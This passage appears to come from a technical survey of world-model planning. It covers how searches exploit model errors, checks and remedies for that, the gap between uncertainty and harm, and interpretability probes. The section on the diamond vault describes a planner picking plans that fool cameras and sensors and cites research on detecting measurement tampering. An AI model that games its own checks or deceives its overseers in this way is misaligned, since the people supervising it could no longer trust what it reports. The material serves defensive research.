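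### Plans that get worse as the search continues

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens with published world models. They ran each planner once per problem. After every round of the search, they executed the current plan in a simulator and compared its predicted cost with its true cost. Nobody tampered with the models or their inputs. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) instead studies attacks in which an outsider alters the robot's images.

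The clearest case was Wall, another task with two rooms and a door. The world model was DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a fixed, pretrained network extracts from images. In each round, the cross-entropy method drew 300 action sequences and kept the 30 with the best predicted scores. Its plans solved 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile the predicted scores kept improving, so an engineer who watched only the model's output would have concluded that the search was still making progress.

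Tian and colleagues take the problems that a planner solves in at least one round and define its adversarial rate as the fraction of these that its final plan fails to solve. They measured this rate for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. MPPI is another planner that samples action sequences.

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved in some round | Failed by final plan | Adversarial rate |
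|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | PushT | Cross-entropy | 178 | 15 | 8% |
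| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The PointMaze result agrees with what Agrawal and colleagues found on that maze, but the other rows show that the cross-entropy method is not safe on every task.

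To see why the plans got worse, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from the same round and compared their predicted and true costs. In round 10 on Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates appeared in their true costs. By round 20 only 44% did, so more than half of a plan's apparent advantage was model error.

Restricting every action to the range found in the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% but left it at 16% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. Only 3% of the actions on Cube were out of range before the restriction. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

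Part of the effect on Wall came from a mistake in the data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the recorded images, but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both, and the adversarial plans contained movements that were too large, which exploited the error. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, the adversarial rate fell to 5% and final success rose to 82%. Further training on the uncorrected positions achieved only 42% on a subset of 50 problems. The released model had a normal error on held-out data, which presumably contained the same mistake. The high rates on Wall are therefore a poor guide to how common the problem is, but the three affected combinations on other tasks still lost 16% to 47%.

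The figures also come from a single search without replanning. The published procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, and with a second plan the ordinary planner solved 88% of the problems. On Cube, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%.

Planners also fail for reasons unrelated to exploitation. Wang and colleagues accept that search exposes a system to model error but warn against blaming the model for every later failure. To tell the causes apart, Jia and colleagues took each failed search and used the model to score a plan known to work. If this plan scored better than every recorded candidate, the search had missed it. If not, the fault lay in the model's scoring. On the official test episodes of PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the search had missed a better-scoring working plan in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. On Wall, it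 had missed one in 19 of 25. *IMWM* (2026) reports that replacing the learned predictor with the exact dynamics barely improved a planner, because its search was too limited.

The two results for Wall can both be true. A search can abandon a working plan for an adversarial one with a lower predicted cost, even though another working plan that it never sampled would have had a lower predicted cost than either. Better candidates would then help, even though the search had exploited an error.

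On Metaworld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, Jia and colleagues found the opposite of the PushT result. The known solution never had a lower cost than the planner's candidates. The cost was sound, since it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when they computed it from the real outcome, but the AUROC was only 0.54 when they computed it from the model's prediction.

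### Scores computed from the prediction

An uncertainty score would be enough if it could pick out the adversarial plans. Tian and colleagues tested this on the problems that an earlier round of the cross-entropy search had solved. On these problems, every later plan either still worked or had become adversarial. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing working plans from adversarial ones.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
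|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance of the last predicted state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other out-of-distribution scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the prediction, and none exceeds 0.63. The predicted cost cannot help much because the planner has already minimised it. The distance score has a similar problem because the planner searches for predictions that end near the goal. The goal is an ordinary scene, so the predicted end of an adversarial plan also looks familiar. This predicted end was as close to the training data as a real image for all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and for 95% of those on Cube.

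These scores did little better than guessing on the plans the planner selected. However, the comparison covers only two tasks, and the distance score was computed on predicted states, whereas Seo and colleagues recommend scoring transitions.

Ensemble disagreement did better as a penalty. Tian and colleagues retrained the Wall predictor four times and penalised plans on which the four new predictors and the released one disagreed. Final success rose from 39% to 61%, which is good evidence that disagreement can steer a search away from some of the model's errors. This was still well below the 82% that the corrected data made possible. If the retrained predictors learned from the same faulty positions, disagreement would have missed the errors they shared.

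### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues propose a different signal, which checks whether a plan's actions fit the states that the model predicts for them. They train a small network g, called an inverse-dynamics model, on consecutive recorded images to estimate the action that led from one latent state to the next. During planning, g estimates the actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes the plan if these estimates differ from the planned actions.

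The world models in these tests predict one latent state for every block of five actions. Many blocks lead to the same next state, since a step left followed by a step right ends in the same place as a step right followed by a step left. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom it explained 96% of the variance in the sums, while a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

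Let sₜ be the sum of the planned actions in block t and ẑₜ the predicted latent state at its start. The residual r is the average over the blocks of

‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − sₜ‖²,

and the planner minimises the predicted cost plus λr. It rescales λ in every round so that the penalty's effect does not depend on the units of r. The check does not have to identify adversarial plans on its own. It only has to reverse the order of two plans. If a working plan has a predicted cost of 0.20 and an adversarial plan 0.05, the working plan wins when λ times the difference between their residuals exceeds 0.15. With λ = 0.5, the adversarial plan's residual has to be more than 0.30 larger.

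| Share of problems solved | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search, cross-entropy method | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Single search, with the check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| With replanning, cross-entropy method | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| With replanning, with the check | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

On Wall, the check reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 10% without correcting the faulty data. It raised success from 0.56 to 0.94 with MPPI on JEPA-WM. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time in the main tests. Stopping the search early, at a round chosen on separate problems, gave success rates of only 0.56 on Wall and 0.68 on Cube.

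The check reduced success where the search was already sound, from 0.67 to 0.52 on PushT with JEPA-WM and from 1.00 to 0.92 on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues advise engineers to measure the adversarial rate first, on about 50 problems, and not to add the check to planners with a low rate. Measuring it requires executing plans that may fail, which is easy in a simulator but can be expensive or dangerous on a robot.

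A harder search may also defeat the check, because the planner minimises λr along with the rest of its objective and so optimises its plans to pass. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors of adversarial images failed against inputs that attackers had optimised to pass them. In their own tests, tripling the candidates per round left success on Wall about the same, at 0.78, but doubling the number of rounds lowered it from 0.76 to 0.65. Doubling the rounds raised success slightly on Cube, to 0.82, and hardly changed it on TwoRoom. The drop on Wall could be explained by the longer search finding plans that scored well under the model and also passed the check, but the experiment does not establish that cause.

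Some errors could pass even without a harder search, because the residual measures whether a prediction is consistent with the plan, not whether it is true. For example, if the model predicts that a robot on ice will stop as it does on a dry floor, the predicted movement fits the action perfectly but is wrong.

### Any imperfect model misranks some policies

A more accurate model gives a search fewer errors to exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks how accurate a model would have to be to leave none, and gives a formal definition of exploitation. Let J(π) be the return of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its return according to the model. The model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

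J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In words, the model ranks two policies the wrong way round.

The main theorem is that the model is always exploitable in environments with finitely many situations and actions if three conditions hold. The set of policies must contain an open subset, meaning that the set contains some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The policies must not all have the same return, and the model must rank at least one pair of them incorrectly.

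The proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy increase J and Ĵ. If the two directions differ at some policy, some change increases one return and decreases the other. Small steps from that policy along this change and in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If the directions coincide throughout an open subset, however small, the algebraic form of the returns implies that J and Ĵ rank all policies identically, which the theorem has excluded.

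An engineer cannot remove all reversals by keeping the planner close to good behaviour. The theorem still holds if the set includes only policies whose true return is within a small margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies. It does not cover a planner that compares a finite list of plans, and the paper leaves open which conditions would prevent exploitation in that case.

The theorem gives no information about the size of the loss. The two policies may differ by a negligible amount, and a planner may never choose either of them. The paper therefore adds a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if both gaps exceed ε, one in the real environment and the other in the model. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next situation, over all situations and actions. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is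 roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon is at most

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The paper calls H the safe horizon. With ε = 1, it is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001, so planning about ten times further requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

The bound is tight, and the example that proves it shows how much return a planner can lose because of a small model error. A machine earns a reward of 1 per step while it works. One action is safe, and the other has a 1% chance per step of permanently breaking the machine. The model has the two actions swapped, so its one-step probabilities are off by at most one percentage point. But with γ = 0.99, the safe action earns 100 in reality and the risky one about 50, while the model predicts the reverse. A planner that relies on the model therefore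 picks the risky action and loses about half the possible return.

Even a perfect estimate of the one-step error would not help here, because it would be 0.01 for both actions. Any threshold would accept both or reject both, and a penalty on the estimate would lower both scores equally while the machine is working. The example is a worst case, since a learned model's errors need not always favour the worse action. The bound also depends on δ, which engineers can seldom measure for every situation and action.

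### Training the model against the search

If a planner finds errors in the world model, engineers can execute its plans, record what happens and train the model on the results. Agrawal and colleagues tested this method, which they call Online World Modeling, with a planner that uses gradient descent. They repeatedly ran the planner, replayed its actions in a simulator and added the true outcomes to the training data.

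They also tested Adversarial World Modeling, which needs no simulator. It starts from a recorded transition with latent state z, action a and outcome z′. It then looks for small changes δ_z and δ_a to the state and the action that make the model's prediction worse, and trains the model f to minimise

‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

at these changed inputs. The table gives success rates in percent, all with replanning.

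| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After Online World Modeling | After Adversarial World Modeling | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |

Training on the planner's own mistakes helped on only one of three tasks, and it did not reduce the gap between predicted and real loss. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not the main cause of the gap, and point instead to the shape of the loss as the actions vary. The original model's loss had many dips that could trap a gradient search, and adversarial training smoothed them out. Their conclusion about missing data is narrow, because Hansen and Wang found that well-chosen recordings did improve planning on tasks new to the model.

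Adversarial training may have its own drawback. It changes the action but keeps the target z′ the same, so the model learns that small changes in an action make little difference. That is wrong when a difference of a few centimetres can make the robot hit the door frame. Agrawal and colleagues report that performance can fall if the changes to the action are too large.

*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the model to compare the consequences of the recorded action with those of alternative actions, and reports a much lower real planning error. All these methods change where the model's errors lie. The planner then searches the new model, so an engineer has to measure the gap again after training.

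### Judging proposals instead of optimising them

Another remedy limits the search instead of changing the model. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has a separate network propose plans and uses the world model only to choose among them. Liu, Fang and colleagues first executed a gradient planner's plans from 720 saved situations in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, and measured the distance to the current subgoal in latent space. This real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps of gradient descent, then rose slightly to 23.4 by step 90. The error predicted by the world model kept falling, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

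Gradients are risky because they can lead a planner toward plans whose cost the model underestimates. If ε is the size of that underestimate, the predicted cost is the true cost minus ε, and the step that lowers it fastest combines a direction that lowers the true cost with one that raises ε. When a planner ranks a fixed set of plans, only differences in ε between them can distort the ranking. A gradient is distorted by how fast ε changes as the actions change, which can be large even when ε is small.

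Liu, Fang and colleagues then tested how well the same model ranked plans from three sources. In each of 300 saved situations, they executed eight plans from each source.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation of predicted and real error | Best plan chosen | Real error of chosen plan | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
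| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model was no use for ranking the results of a long search. Its rankings of the other plans were informative, though far from reliable. Correlation should drop somewhat whenever every candidate already has a low predicted cost, because little variation is left to rank. But the average optimism of 17.4 shows that the search had also found errors in the model. The model's rankings were most accurate for the recorded actions, but the plans it chose from them were the worst, because those actions came from robots in similar situations with other goals.

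The proposal network learns from recordings which actions lead from one situation to another. Given the current situation and a goal, it generates candidate actions, and the frozen world model picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The table shows success on AntMaze, averaged over three world models, and the computation needed per episode.

| Planner | Success | Computation (trillion operations) |
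|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 67.6% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no choice | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Choice among proposals | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Choice after five gradient steps | 89.1% | 5.11 |

The world model contributed, since choosing among proposals did much better than executing a single one. A little optimisation also helped, as long as a penalty kept each plan close to the original proposal. On one of the models, success rose from 84.0% with no gradient steps to 94.7% with two, then fell to 90.7% with twenty. The planner sets subgoals as well as movements, and choosing among proposals reduced the share of subgoals inside walls from 2.31% to 0.31%, as measured by a probe.

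This method works without any uncertainty score, because the proposals keep the planner close to behaviour in the model's training data. However, a network trained on recordings is unlikely to propose a good plan that resembles none of them, and comparing a very large number of proposals would bring back the optimizer's curse.

A planner that chooses among recorded action sequences needs a world model that can rank them accurately. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved recorded sequences whose start and end positions matched the task. When the planner used the world model to choose among these sequences, it solved at most 87 tasks. Executing the average of the 30 closest sequences, without using the model, solved 127.

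## Model uncertainty and harm are different quantities

Some harmful outcomes are easy to predict, so even a perfect measure of a model's errors would not be a measure of danger. Suppose a robot stands at the top of a staircase, and its model correctly predicts that another step forward will make it fall. The ensemble members' predictions all agree, the scene resembles the training data, and the prediction error is zero. If the robot instead nudges a ball across a carpet, the model may be unable to predict where the ball will stop, even though every possible outcome is harmless.

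The expected harm of an action is

E[harm] = Σ p(outcome) × cost(outcome),

summed over the possible outcomes. Uncertainty depends only on the probabilities. If the model gives the fall a probability of 99% and a fall costs 100 points, the expected harm is 99 points, but the entropy of the prediction is only 0.08 bits. If the ball is equally likely to stop in any of eight places, the entropy is 3 bits and the expected harm is zero. A planner that only minimised entropy would choose the stairs.

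A planner that subtracts uncertainty from reward can still avoid the stairs if the reward already counts a fall as bad. Many scores leave out such harms. In TwoRoom, a plan's score depends only on how close its last predicted state is to the goal, so a plan that scrapes the robot along the wall is not penalized if it ends in the right place.

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a literature survey, treats uncertainty as one attribute of a hazard. An agent that fully understands its surroundings can avoid a stationary obstacle, but slippery ground next to a hazard remains dangerous to it. Uncertainty can still be a useful proxy for harm in environments where unfamiliar outcomes tend to be bad.

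### Avoiding uncertainty and hitting obstacles

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, a small workshop study, compared uncertainty with more direct measures of danger. A simulated robot had to cross an arena of 10 by 10 metres with eight stationary and four moving obstacles. It sensed its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances along 32 beams. At each step, the planner compared 50 action sequences by how close each would bring the robot to its goal, plus a small charge for large actions. Wang then added one of four penalties, with weight λ:

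- **Ensemble disagreement** about the robot's next states.
- **A collision predictor**, a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps, each labelled by whether a collision followed.
- **Time to collision**, the number of predicted steps until an obstacle is less than 0.4 metres away.
- **Distance to obstacles**, the shortest distance between the robot's predicted path and the obstacles' current positions.

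The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision. The last row gives each signal's AUROC for distinguishing states with a collision from states without one.

| Weight λ | Ensemble disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.97 | not given | 1.00 |

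The collision rate rose from 26% to 34% with the disagreement penalty and fell with the other penalties. Wang reports no statistical test for the rise. Treating the two sets of episodes as independent gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 17 percentage points for the change, so the disagreement penalty may not have done harm, but it is unlikely to have helped much. The evidence that it did worse than the collision predictor is much stronger (p < 0.0001).

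The comparison favours the direct measures in one respect, because with λ = 0 the score gave the planner no reason to avoid obstacles, and disagreement did not provide one. The experiment shows that disagreement is a poor replacement for a collision penalty, but it doesn't test whether disagreement would help a planner that already has one. The AUROC of 1.00 is unsurprising, because the simulator records a collision when the robot comes within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, so distance practically defines the label. The 0.97 is harder to explain, because according to the paper the predictor receives the robot's state and action but not the positions of the obstacles, which change in every episode. Either the description is incomplete or the predictor relied on some other regularity.

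Wang attributes the result to where the ensemble members disagree. Once the lidar has picked up an obstacle, its effect on the next observations is fairly easy to predict, so the members agree near it. They disagree more in open areas, where the training data is sparse. A planner that avoids disagreement may therefore leave open ground for a narrow passage between obstacles. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was 0.11. It was 0.21 near stationary obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. The last value is practically zero, so it is better evidence that disagreement gives no warning of moving obstacles than that disagreement falls as they get closer.

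Better predictions did not make the robot much safer either. With the same planner, a model with a mean squared error of 0.72 led to collisions in 12% of episodes, and one with twice that error in 14%. An ensemble with an error of 0.90 had the highest collision rate, at 38%. For one type of model, increasing the training data from 25 to 400 episodes cut the error by a factor of 3.4, but the collision rate fell only from 16% to 14%.

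Wang restricts the conclusion to settings where the robot observes only part of the situation and costs jump sharply, as they do at the edge of an obstacle. Wang writes that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly where the robot observes everything and the dynamics are smooth. That would fit the gains from such penalties on simulated running robots, although those gains also had other causes. Wang recommends first measuring any proposed signal's AUROC against real outcomes and rejecting signals that score below 0.65, a test that disagreement fails here. Passing would not be enough, because held-out data does not contain the plans that a search selects.

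### The diamond in the vault

Wang's robot could at least measure its distance to an obstacle. The problem is harder when the harm never appears in anything the model predicts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond with many machines too complicated for people to operate. A learned predictor takes recent images from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted video the second model rates highly.

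Some action sequences let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake, or make the camera show an old picture. The predictor may forecast the video perfectly, because the camera will show a diamond. The planner can choose such a plan without having deception as a goal, because it ranks plans by how good the video looks, and this video looks as good as one of a diamond that is still there.

| | Vault stays locked | Thief leaves a perfect fake |
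|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the camera shows a diamond | 99% | 99% |
| What the camera shows | A diamond | A diamond |
| Prediction error | None | None |
| Is the diamond in the vault? | Yes | No |

The members of an ensemble can agree on the video for both plans, their confidence can be well calibrated, and a conformal interval can contain the real image. These methods compare predictions with other predictions or with observations, but the two plans differ only in a fact that the observations don't include.

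On the icy floor, the prediction was wrong, and the robot's camera revealed the error once the robot had slid. Cao and Bansal's filter depends on such errors, and it would presumably find none in the vault, where the predicted and observed images match. More training data would not help either, because it would only make the model better at predicting the camera's misleading images. An out-of-distribution score might flag the theft if the actions were unusual, but it would also flag harmless unusual actions, and it would stay low if the training data included similar thefts.

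An engineer could install more cameras, or sensors that monitor one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because a more capable planner might find actions that fool all the sensors together. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the problem into four text-based tests for language models, in which a detector has to find the cases where every measurement looks good but the desired outcome did not occur. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* tries to distinguish the same cases by examining the model's internals.

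The vault is a thought experiment that its inventors call a simplified caricature, so it provides no evidence of how often planners would find such plans. But its logical point does not depend on advanced technology. A score computed from predicted observations cannot detect any harm that leaves those observations unchanged.

### Adding a predictor of harm

A natural way to account for harm is to train a separate model to predict it and to penalise plans that the model rates as dangerous. Wang's collision predictor is an example. Such predictors can also be combined with uncertainty estimates. In the block-pulling test by Seo and colleagues, a filter that used both labelled failures and uncertainty failed less often than one that used either alone.

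A harm predictor needs labelled examples, which may be hard to get. Engineers can easily simulate collisions, but they can't set fire to hundreds of real kitchens to train a fire predictor. The labels also cover only the harms that somebody thought to record. Calibration requires more examples, which must be kept out of training. An engineer needs at least 49 such examples of harmful actions to guarantee, using conformal prediction, that a filter accepts at most 2% of harmful actions.

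Even when the labels are correct, the predictor's input may lack the information needed to predict harm. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. Training labels came from an infrared camera. A filter that also used infrared images during the test lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one that used only ordinary colour images failed in 85% of them.

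Overall accuracy would have partly hidden the problem. A simple classifier given the encoded colour images labelled 87% of them correctly, but the average of its accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe images was only 63%. Kim and colleagues estimated that the colour images supplied 22% of the information needed to determine the label, compared with 80% for the infrared images.

In their second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera could show a spill once it happened but not whether the bottle was full. The harm predictor put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, it made this mistake only once. Kim and colleagues found that training with the additional sensor could improve safety even when the robot later had only the colour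 camera, though the robot also became more cautious.

A world model's encoder sometimes discards a hazard that the camera captured. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that if two situations have the same latent state, any filter that uses only that state and the proposed action must treat them alike. The paper demonstrates this with a ball in a simulated maze, where a block appeared at a random position. The images showed the block, but the latent state did not retain it. In 600 pairs of scenes, the same action was safe with the block in one place and harmful with it in another. A filter using this latent state gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

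They then trained a harm classifier on each of three latent states and calibrated it to accept about 2% of harmful actions.

| What the classifier reads | Harmful actions accepted | Accepted when the block was the cause | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent state of the world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Latent state of a world model also trained on harm labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
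| Latent state of a separate encoder trained only on harm labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target overall, because most harmful actions involved the walls, which never moved. But the filter on the ordinary latent state accepted 15.3% of the actions that were harmful because of the block. An engineer who checked only the overall rate would have missed this.

The separate encoder largely solved the problem. With its filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, the same share as without a filter. Wall collisions fell from 37% to 6% of episodes, and block collisions from 11% to 1%. This is good evidence that a harm predictor can work when labels are plentiful and the camera shows the hazard. However, the test covered one simulated maze, and the conformal guarantee applies to the random actions in the recordings, not to actions a planner proposes.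 Mootz and colleagues leave that extension for future work.

### Unfamiliar harms and the search

A harm predictor is itself a learned model, so it can be wrong about unfamiliar cases. Seo and colleagues trained a simulated car on 1,000 expert runs that never hit an obstacle and 50 random runs that might. With so few examples near the obstacle, a filter based only on labelled failures classified some unsafe states as safe. Adding an uncertainty signal made the filter more accurate. Errors in the world model matter too, because the predictor often evaluates imagined states. In Cao and Bansal's tests on their simulated arm, a filter that did not correct for these errors intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save, even though the conditions had not changed.

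In the vault example, the difficulty lies in the labels. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that shares the video model's internal computation and learns to answer whether the diamond is still there. People label only training videos simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. At least two predictors fit these labels equally well. One reports whether the diamond is there, and the other reports whether a person watching the video would believe it is. Their answers match in training and differ only when the video is deceptive. If people sometimes mislabel videos, the second predictor fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

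Labels based on the true outcome would favour the first predictor. To get them, somebody could open the vault and check, or a trusted person could stage a theft, try to fool the other observers and then label the video truthfully. But a predictor that imitates a very thorough human investigator could still match all of these labels, and it would fail on a theft that depends on physics no human knows. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in every case they can imagine, so they count this possibility as a failure of the approach. They say it is not obvious whether training would produce the right predictor or the wrong one.

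Once the score includes predicted harm, the planner's search favours harmful plans that the predictor rates as safe, just as it favours errors that an uncertainty detector misses. Wang's collision predictor had an AUROC of 0.97, yet 14% of episodes still ended in a collision, compared with 1% when the planner used the distance penalty. Both penalties used the same world model, so errors in the robot's predicted position are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Part of it may come from the search selecting plans that the predictor wrongly rated as safe, from how the two penalties were weighted, and from whatever the predictor could not observe.

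An engineer could train several harm predictors and reject plans on which they disagree. This would catch some errors, but predictors trained on the same labels can make the same errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with reward models. In the vault, every predictor could learn what a human observer would believe, and all of them would then predict that the diamond is safe.

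## What interpretability could add

Engineers can use uncertainty estimates and harm predictors without learning how a world model reaches its predictions. Some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions need models that people can understand, while others think a good enough track record can replace understanding.

### Understanding or a track record

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that are interpretable from the start. Rudin thinks the usual alternative, adding a second method to explain an opaque model's outputs, is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as an opaque one. Machine learning developed mainly around low-stakes problems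 such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, but in a high-stakes decision even one false alarm or missed danger may be unacceptable. According to the paper, it is unclear whether such decisions ever require an opaque model.

Alex John London (2019) and Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) argue that demonstrated reliability can justify relying on an opaque model. They write about medicine, where doctors have long prescribed drugs known to work before anyone understood how. On this view, a hospital may trust an opaque diagnostic system that has proved accurate on patients like its own.

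A model's track record supports trusting it only in cases that resemble its tests, and a planner's search goes beyond those cases. DINO-WM's error on held-out data was normal, but as its planner kept searching, it replaced working plans with failing ones. The medical equivalent would be to test a system on ordinary prescriptions and then have it search thousands of untried treatments for the one it rates best.

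An engineer can instead test the whole system by executing the plans that the planner selects. If 3,000 independent plans in a row succeed, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would fail, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This is good evidence for a robot whose failures do little damage, but the test is rarely practical when one failure destroys the robot. The result also no longer applies if the engineer retrains the model or lengthens the search, or if the floor freezes.

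Rudin's advice depends on finding an interpretable model that is accurate enough, which is hard when the input is a camera image. As a partial solution, Wang and colleagues describe world models that predict the positions of objects or which parts of a space will be occupied. These models represent geometry more explicitly than an ordinary latent state does, but they rely on detecting and tracking objects correctly and can miss rare or hidden ones.

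A readable model can also be wrong. Take the standard equation for how far a sliding object travels before it stops,

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. With a value of μ measured on a dry floor, the equation gives 1.0 metres for the robot in the earlier example, and on ice it is wrong by the same half metre as the ensemble. However, an engineer who reads it can see that one fixed number stands for every floor, and can work out that the robot will slide 1.5 metres if friction drops by a third. The five ensemble members make the same assumption without showing it.

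### An audit with three gates

Nobody can read a typical latent state like an equation, so researchers use probes to look for particular quantities in it. Vakalis used them to test whether a model that represents a quantity also predicts correctly how actions change it. The main test used Cheetah, the simulated runner, and the quantity was the speed of its body. Vakalis calls the steps gates, because a model has to pass the first two before the third can count for or against it:

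1. Train a linear probe to read the speed from encoded real images, and check it on situations that were not used for training.
2. Execute different actions from the same starting situation in the simulator, encode the resulting images and check that the probe can detect how the actions changed the speed.
3. Have the model imagine the same actions, apply the probe to the imagined states and compare the predicted changes with the real ones.

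Without the first two gates, an engineer could wrongly blame the predictor when the encoder had discarded the speed or the actions had changed the speed too little for the probe to detect. Vakalis fixed the probes and the pass marks on 48 sets of situations before scoring each model on 96 other sets. Each set had three starting situations and six controlled changes to the motor commands, and Vakalis measured the speed after five simulation steps.

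The table gives the results as R², where 1 is a perfect match. For the effects of actions, a negative value means the prediction was worse than assuming the action had no effect. The last row comes from Finger Spin, a second task in which a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge and the probe reads the hinge's velocity.

| Task and models | Quantity read from real images | Effects read from real images | Effects read from imagined states |
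|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three LeWorldModel versions | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, five PreJEPA versions | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, three LeWorldModel versions | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

A probe could read the runner's speed from the representations of all three LeWorldModel versions, but the models' imagined effects of actions on that speed were much less accurate than a prediction of no effect. On Cheetah, the probe recovered only 13% to 20% of the variation in the real effects even from real images. This weakness cannot explain the whole failure, because the probe was reliably more accurate on real outcomes than on imagined ones.

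Vakalis found that the full predicted change in the latent state pointed in roughly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means the same direction. But the part of the predicted change that the probe uses to estimate speed was almost unrelated to the real effect, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

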